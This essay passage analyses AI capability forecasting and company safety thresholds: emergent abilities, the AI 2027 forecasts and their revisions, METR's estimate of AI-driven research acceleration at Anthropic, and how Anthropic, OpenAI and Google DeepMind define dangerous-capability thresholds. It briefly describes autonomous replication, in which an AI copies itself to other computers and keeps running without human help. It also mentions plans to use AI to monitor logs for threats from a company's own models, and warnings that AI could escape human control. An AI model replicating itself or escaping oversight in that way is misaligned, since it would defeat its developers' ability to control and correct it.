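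So the remaining jumps seem to occur when a model either has or lacks a particular method. Nobody knows how many reported jumps fit this pattern. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, note that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested for an internal mechanism. The evidence also comes mainly from small models. The largest Pythia model in the experiment had 410 million parameters (adjustable values), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

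Even if individual skills also jump suddenly in the largest models, this gives little support to the view that AI progresses in stages. Each jump affects one narrow skill, and if thousands of skills jump at different, partly random times, overall ability will still rise smoothly. A stage would appear only if many skills jumped at the same time.

### Jumps in the history of technology

A better argument for real steps is that other technologies have had them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, happened at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

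AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, spread over 20 of the trends, that each equaled at least ten years of earlier progress, including 39 that equaled at least a century. Many came from sparse or irregular data, but ten events produced jumps of a century or more that clearly departed from a well-established trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message by the equivalent of more than 2,000 years of earlier progress. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by the equivalent of about 7,000 years.

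Large jumps therefore do happen, but we can't infer from the study how often to expect them, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Its figures are at best an upper bound for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends it examined had a jump of ten or more years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018, a period that includes Deep Blue's victory. The other was ImageNet, where the 2012 winner could be compared with only two years of earlier results.

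The choice of measure mattered here too. Discontinuities appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in only two of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per weight but not clearly in destruction per dollar. The assumed shape of the earlier trend can matter as much. The tonnage of the largest British warships had eleven discontinuities when measured against a linear or exponential trend, and none against a hyperbolic one, which accelerates faster.

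Some inventions changed the rate of progress as well as the level. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

### The break in AI progress in 2024

AI progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI studied how the best score to date on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one continuous scale, changed between December 2021 and December 2025. Two connected straight lines fitted the data better than one. The score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 8, 2024, and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI is fairly confident that progress sped up but much less certain about how much and when. Its 90% confidence intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the acceleration and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

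The usual explanation for the break is the arrival of reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of those in September 2024, after the estimated date of the break. The method may account for the early date, because connected lines can't represent a sudden jump. In Epoch AI's more recent data, there was a jump that September, when o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored about four points higher than the best conventional model of that month. Since then the record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. At eight extra points a year, a connected line takes half a year to make up four points, so it has to bend in the spring.

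Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids the problem by fitting a separate line to each of the two kinds of model. On three of four measures, this approach fitted the data best and showed an initial jump followed by progress two to three times as fast.

The four-point jump was small, equal to about eight months of progress at the rate of the conventional models and far below AI Impacts' minimum of ten years. The change of slope matters much more, because it adds 16 points in two years. Stage thinking deserves some credit, because OpenAI's ladder had "Reasoners" as its second level two months before the release, and their arrival coincided with a measurable change. However, the company presumably knew what it was about to release.

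### Telling a change of slope from an effect of the measure

The simplest check is to convert percentages into log-odds, the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. On the logistic curve above, the gains from 8% to 15% and from 15% to 26% look like acceleration, but each is 0.71 in log-odds, the same as the gain from 2% to 4%. Had the score risen from 8% to 26% in a single year, the gain would have been 1.43, and the forecaster would have had good reason to think progress had doubled in speed. For a task in which every step must be right, counting mistakes per step serves the same purpose.

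Neither conversion works on a score of zero. More questions or partial credit may help, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) offers a third method, which is to give models part of a worked solution and measure how scores rise with the size of the hint. In one family of models tested on school mathematics problems, scores without hints stayed near zero until 10²² FLOP. When shown a random half of the words in each solution, models with a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%.

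The researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the unhinted score of a model with a thousand times more compute, and came within three points of the actual 25.9%. The standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they report, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The hint-based method needs a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the hints, so it couldn't have shown how close AI was to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

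Another check is to compare when the bend appears on different tests. A pass mark produces a bend when the score rises above zero, which happens later on harder tests. A real change of speed should affect many tests at once. The 2024 break mostly passes this check, since it appears in ECI, in a mathematics index and in the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. It doesn't appear in WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI might have missed a break there because it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. But the other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can easily check answers during training, and the acceleration may be limited to such work.

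The mix of tests in an index can have a similar effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's. His best guess is that they differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch AI's scale. A bend in only one index could therefore mean that AI progress has sped up in one kind of work.

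A forecaster should also test a supposed break on later data. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and compared how well they predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning models did best overall, but on any single measure several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well. The data show that progress sped up, but not whether it changed speed once or has been accelerating all along. If it changed speed once, a forecaster can extend the new rate, but if it is steadily accelerating, that forecast will be too slow.

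## Forecasts built as chains of milestones: AI 2027 and its revisions

Some forecasters date several stages in sequence. They define a series of milestones, estimate when AI will reach the first, and estimate how much more research each later one requires. They also assume that AI at each milestone speeds up research, which shortens the wait for the next:

wait = years of research at the old pace ÷ speed-up

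Suppose the first milestone is two years away. Without help from AI, researchers would need four more years to reach the second and another 20 to reach the third. If AI makes research five times as fast after the first milestone and 25 times as fast after the second, each of those waits shrinks to 0.8 years. The third milestone then arrives in 3.6 years instead of 26. With speed-ups half as large, it arrives in 5.2 years. Most of the difference between a slow forecast and a fast one therefore comes from speed-ups that nobody has observed yet.

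### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the best-known forecast of this kind, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading AI company fully automates coding and then develops superintelligence, both in 2027. The first milestone is the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The next is an AI that is better at AI research than the best human researchers.

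The group forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder in two ways. One method extrapolated the growth of AI's time horizon, as measured by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, until the horizon seemed long enough. The other was itself a short chain of milestones. It started from the date when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company.

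A story like this tends to reach its milestones earlier than its writers forecast. Suppose each of three gaps has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. A writer who picks the most likely length for each gap describes a three-year sequence, which has a probability of only 12.5%. The median total is six years. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of 2030 for the superhuman coder, according to the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

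### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the calculations behind the first milestone. One of the main targets was a curve to which the forecasters had given 45% of the weight. On this curve, the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period:

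4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a fraction of a second. Anyone who adopts the curve is therefore assuming that the milestone will arrive within four years, and the measured ability of current models affects only when in that period it arrives.

The group's reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, defends faster-than-exponential growth in principle. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. A horizon that doubles at a fixed pace never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point if such an AI is possible. This argument is reasonable for the far end of the curve, but it doesn't show that the doublings have begun to speed up or that 10% is the right rate. The group conceded that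 its thinking on this had been underdeveloped, but it now believes the faster-than-exponential curve deserved a probability above 45%.

They also confirmed a bug in the code that calculates how much AI speeds up research. titotal had run the model backwards and found that it fitted past progress badly, mostly because of this bug. Fixing it alone delayed the median forecast for the superhuman coder by nine months. Further corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, brought the total shift in the time-horizon method to more than two years, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

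titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little theoretical or empirical support, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that such decisions involve a forecast anyway. Someone who starts law school is betting that AI will not soon make the degree worthless, and an explicit probability at least exposes that bet to criticism. He has a point, but the size of the corrections suggests that readers should have paid more attention to the range of dates than to any single one.

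Errors in a chain can also reinforce each other. If three gaps each have a standard deviation of one year and their errors are unrelated, some of the errors cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of about 1.7 years. If one mistaken assumption stretches or shrinks all three gaps together, the total has a standard deviation of three years. Misjudging how much AI speeds up research has this effect, because every gap depends on that speedup.

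### The model of December 2025

The group then built a new model, the AI Futures Model, with three stages.

| Stage | Milestone at its end | Meaning of the milestone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automating coding | Automated Coder (AC) | the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Automating research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
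| Intelligence explosion | artificial superintelligence | AI leads the best people by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model also includes a milestone between SAR and superintelligence called Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

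The underlying model is continuous. The same formulas apply in all three stages, and AI takes over more coding and gains better research taste as "effective compute" grows. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Each milestone is a point on these curves, so a simulated company doesn't suddenly change speed when it reaches one.

The stages are still useful because the main obstacle to progress changes. Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, since researchers have limited computing power for experiments. Progress then depends increasingly on choosing the right experiments. After SAR, the pace depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come faster. In some simulations the step from SAR to superintelligence takes months, and in others the acceleration fades until more computing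 power is available. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year.

The new model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, more because of changes to the modelling than because of new evidence. In particular, the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it automated all coding.

Effects that begin before a milestone are easy to neglect. METR (2026) criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports in May for overlooking that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it. The AI Futures Model did include such early effects, so its forecasts depended on their assumed size.

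### How long a time horizon is long enough?

A forecaster who uses the time horizon to predict when AC will arrive has to decide how long a horizon AC requires. In the 2025 calculations, one forecaster chose tasks of 1.5 months and Lifland chose ten years, which is 80 times as long, or 6.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, two people who agreed on every measurement and on the future trend would still date AC, the first milestone, 28 months apart because of this choice alone.

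The horizon required for AC also changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April 2026, reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also reduced the required horizon from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that reduction brings AC forward by about six months, so roughly a third of the shift in his forecast may have come from lowering the requirement.

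By August, it was unclear to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. One reason is that a model's horizon varies greatly with the type of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the horizon at 50% reliability is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks when the results are easy and cheap to check, but two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies.

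The gap may be even wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work with estimates based on METR's tests, and finds that the METR-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer. This unevenness makes it hard to choose a horizon at which AI could replace all of a company's programmers, because their work includes every kind of task.

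### Replacing the horizon with measured uplift

The August update therefore added two other ways to date AC, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. The authors prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the gain is uplift minus 1, and their simplest model assumes that this gain doubles at a constant pace:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

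Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x for coding, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028 if the count starts in August 2026. Each of the other rows below changes one of his three values.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | AC arrives |
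| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |

The choice of threshold matters much less here than with time horizons. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the median value in the full AI Futures Model, delays AC by less than four months. The uncertainty comes from estimates of today's uplift, which put AC anywhere from 2027 to 2029.

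The low figure of 1.2x is the top of a range that METR found in an earlier study, which probably understated uplift because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The high figure of 4x is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it means that Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. Redwood considers this very unlikely.

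Staff surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this estimate to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend. They argue that staff who always exaggerate by the same amount would not distort the growth rate much. However, the result is sensitive to the first survey's low figure. If the correct figure was 1.5x, the gain grew only sixfold, and the doubling time before the Mythos Preview adjustment is 2.7 months.

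After weighing the three methods and other considerations, the authors gave median dates for AC of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). The methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less encouraging because the same person guessed the values for all three methods.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

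Within three months, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided much better evidence about the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between mid-August and late October 2026, doing the work of two to three full-time employees, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

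The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Seeing it might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

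The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
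| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR offers two possible reasons why the last figure is lower. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, rather than a lasting change of speed. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

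METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that the computing power researchers use for experiments is another cause, since more experiments could speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes Anthropic has already crossed an acceleration threshold in its own safety policy.

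### Stages or parameter values?

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. A simple calculation gives about the same result, since 80% of the 0.9 by which the index has accelerated is 0.72. In August, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

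The forecasting error is larger than it looks because the speed-up covers overall progress. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of progress. If progress rose with the square root of research labour, for example, a 1.7x speed-up would require 2.9 times as much labour.

Part of the miss could be a measurement error. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is about 1.24x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz.

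If METR is right, the model's parameter values seem more at fault than its stages. The model already allowed AI to speed up research before AC, so early acceleration did not contradict its structure. *AI 2027* used a similar chain with larger early speed-ups, and the estimated 1.7x is five months ahead of that scenario. The December model still put coding automation before AI research but assumed less early acceleration, which turned out to be too little. However, the group had also changed formulas, so this comparison can't completely isolate the effect of the parameter values.

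The authors examined different parameter values and changes to the model but could not reach a strong conclusion about what went wrong. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is already close to AC. They also infer that each additional point on the ECI has recently increased uplift by a larger factor than before, so a forecaster could predict the index correctly and still underestimate how much AI would help researchers.

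The stages did contribute to the miss in another way, by influencing which evidence the authors watched. All three methods in August were used to date AC. Halstead noted then that the authors were not tracking research taste as an indicator, although preliminary tests put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts on research tasks with checkable results. In the simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If those simulations are right, the main skill of the second stage was well developed before the first stage ended.

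### From a faster start to an earlier superintelligence

After METR's report, all the authors of the November update expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They reached the new forecast with several methods, including these:

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
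| Extend the growth of uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | median February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from discarding nearly all of the model's simulations and keeping the few that match the estimated speed-up. This treats an uncertain measurement as a fact. Suppose the model had given a 4% chance to a speed-up near 1.7x and 40% to one near 1.3x, and METR would be five times as likely to get its result if the true figure were 1.7x. Multiplying the 4% by five gives 20, compared with 40 for 1.3x, so 1.3x would still be twice as likely. Anyone who trusts the model should therefore doubt the measurement, and accepting the measurement anyway leaves less reason to believe the model's date for SAR. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem and still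 put SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The forecasts for later milestones need further assumptions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the date when AI will fully automate AI research from the chance that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. He considers METR's report strong evidence for an earlier date and moderate evidence for this acceleration, which depends on a loop in which more capable AI does more research and so produces still more capable AI. With a fixed amount of computing power, progress accelerates only if each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. A company can have automated much of its research without meeting this condition.

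Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI will master AI research, but think it will then need to wait for data from other fields. In the chain, an earlier SAR automatically means an earlier TED-AI, and the 2025 description of the model calls its translation from AI research to general ability "very rough". Superhuman AI researchers might find ways to learn other work from much less data, but better AI would not make a months-long biology experiment produce data any faster.

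## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic matters for safety policy as well as forecasts, because the company plans extra precautions for when AI accelerates AI progress enough. This is an example of a capability threshold. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, and requires the developer to add safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic published the first policy built on such thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

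The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The company defines a dangerous ability and the safeguards it would call for.
2. It tests each new model for the ability.
3. If the model has the ability, the company adds the safeguards before release.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the release or further training.

Tests are often inconclusive, so the policy also needs a rule for doubtful cases. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was well below a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to release a model that was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold and had the stronger safeguards. A model that might have crossed a threshold therefore needed those safeguards too.

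### How Anthropic took its safety levels apart

Anthropic's first policy grouped its thresholds into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each model's ASL determined the rules for its security and release, much as a pathogen's biosafety level determines how laboratory staff must contain it. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 began when a model either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them once it knew more about such models.

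ASL-3 thus combined two largely unrelated abilities. Knowing how to make a pathogen doesn't help an AI with what Anthropic called autonomous replication and adaptation, which means copying itself to other computers and continuing to run without human help. By October 2024, the company had concluded that this kind of autonomy didn't need ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had first considered, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

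Anthropic had built its policy on levels, but in two steps it clearly rejected the idea that abilities arrive together. In October 2024, it stopped using ASLs to classify models and kept the term only for sets of safeguards, so that it could match precautions to particular abilities. In March 2025, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

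The March update also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower threshold when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one when it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model could still reach the higher threshold first. For example, AI that writes code very quickly could greatly speed up a company's research without being able to do everything a junior researcher does.

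### When tests stop giving an answer

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company hadn't confirmed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for weapons, but could no longer rule it out.

In explaining why it rewrote the policy the following February, Anthropic (2026) said its models knew enough biology to pass most tests it could run quickly, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either.

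Bayes' rule shows why such a test stops being useful. Suppose a company thinks its new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and 95% of dangerous models pass the test.

| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 83% | 1% |
| 90% | 21% | 11% |

When few harmless models pass the test, either result nearly settles whether a model is dangerous, but once most of them pass, a pass provides almost no information. The test worked for weaker models, but it measures textbook knowledge, which models acquired long before anyone could tell whether they would help with the practical work.

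Better tests take longer, and a company that releases a model every few months can't wait a year to learn whether the last one was dangerous. Anthropic supported an extensive trial with real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had become available by the time such studies ended.

The lower threshold for AI research caused similar trouble. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. The tests were only part of the problem, because a junior researcher's job contains many tasks, and a model with uneven abilities can do most of them very well and a few not at all.

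Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed this threshold. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since concluded from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Version 3.0 and its critics

Under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic now lists two sets of measures for each threshold: what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but stopped listing the safeguards that future levels would need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". For the higher thresholds, it instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't cause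 a catastrophe.

Anthropic said it made the change because the ambiguity of the thresholds had weakened its public case for action, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report's conclusion that protection against the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

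Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. An inconclusive test result makes this incentive more dangerous, since the company can then deny that the model crossed the threshold without saying anything false.

Their main concern is that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. A pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else and would have attracted more attention than a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends the release. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They first reacted rather negatively, but on balance they came to prefer that Anthropic honestly describe what it will do rather than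 make promises it wouldn't keep. The lost promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that people easily got the impression that it was binding. A commenter under his post recalls that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. If so, the loss of trust comes from what staff told people as well as from the text, and defining the thresholds better would not repair it.

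A broader criticism followed in November, when the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. This objection concerns whether the company should be in the race at all, so it would apply equally to a policy with perfect thresholds.

### A threshold for faster progress

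Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI research three times in 2026.

| Version | When AI reaches the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | it fully automates entry-level research work (lower threshold) or dramatically accelerates progress (higher threshold) |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI |
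| 3.4 (July 2026) | as in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest extended pace before AI helped significantly |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) left it unclear whether a doubling referred to AI's progress or to researchers' productivity. *Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant AI's progress. Both later versions also require it to be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

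A hypothetical example shows what changed in July. Suppose a capability index rose by at most 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research. It now rises by 12, but would rise by only 6 without AI because the easy discoveries are gone. AI has doubled the rate of progress, so progress is fast enough for version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires double the old record, or 20 points a year, so 12 is too slow. Anthropic reasons that AI in this case may only be offsetting a slowdown, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a good reason, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

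Doubling the pace can require algorithmic efficiency to improve at more than double its usual rate. In Anthropic's illustration, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If training compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which would take three years at the usual rate.

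Cotra uses this kind of calculation to estimate how much AI is already helping Anthropic's researchers. If progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. The match is weak evidence, given the doubts about earlier staff surveys, but even an increase half that size would mean that AI had transformed research at the company before it reached the threshold.

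In a share prospectus amended on November 2, 2026, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it, because METR had found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. The policy's wording favours this reading, because it requires only that AI's role be plausible. The doubling is the weak point in Cotra's argument, since METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3.

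Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a further amendment on November 10. The company based this on expected future models and the overall pace of progress, not on anything observed in current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold and did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's overall trajectory.

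Acting on expectations is sensible here because a faster trend in test scores appears only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its November 2 filing that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than test scores. Anthropic didn't say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen.

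The declaration triggers several of Anthropic's plans. The company intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an outside review of its reports on this work. A stronger commitment, to delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead over its rivals, applies only when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model. The policy defines such a model by the same threshold, so it is unclear how a declaration about the company's pace affects this commitment when no particular model has crossed the threshold.

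### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI still uses a sequence of levels but applies it to each ability separately. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels in each. A model at the High level could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ways to cause severe harm, so the safeguards must also be in place during development.

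The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels in areas including weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its tests are meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels.

The three companies draw the line for AI research in different places:

| Company | Threshold for AI research |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | progress at twice the earlier pace, or AI that could replace all its research staff |
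| OpenAI, High | help equal to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | progress substantially faster than in the past, or AI that could replace any of its AI research teams |

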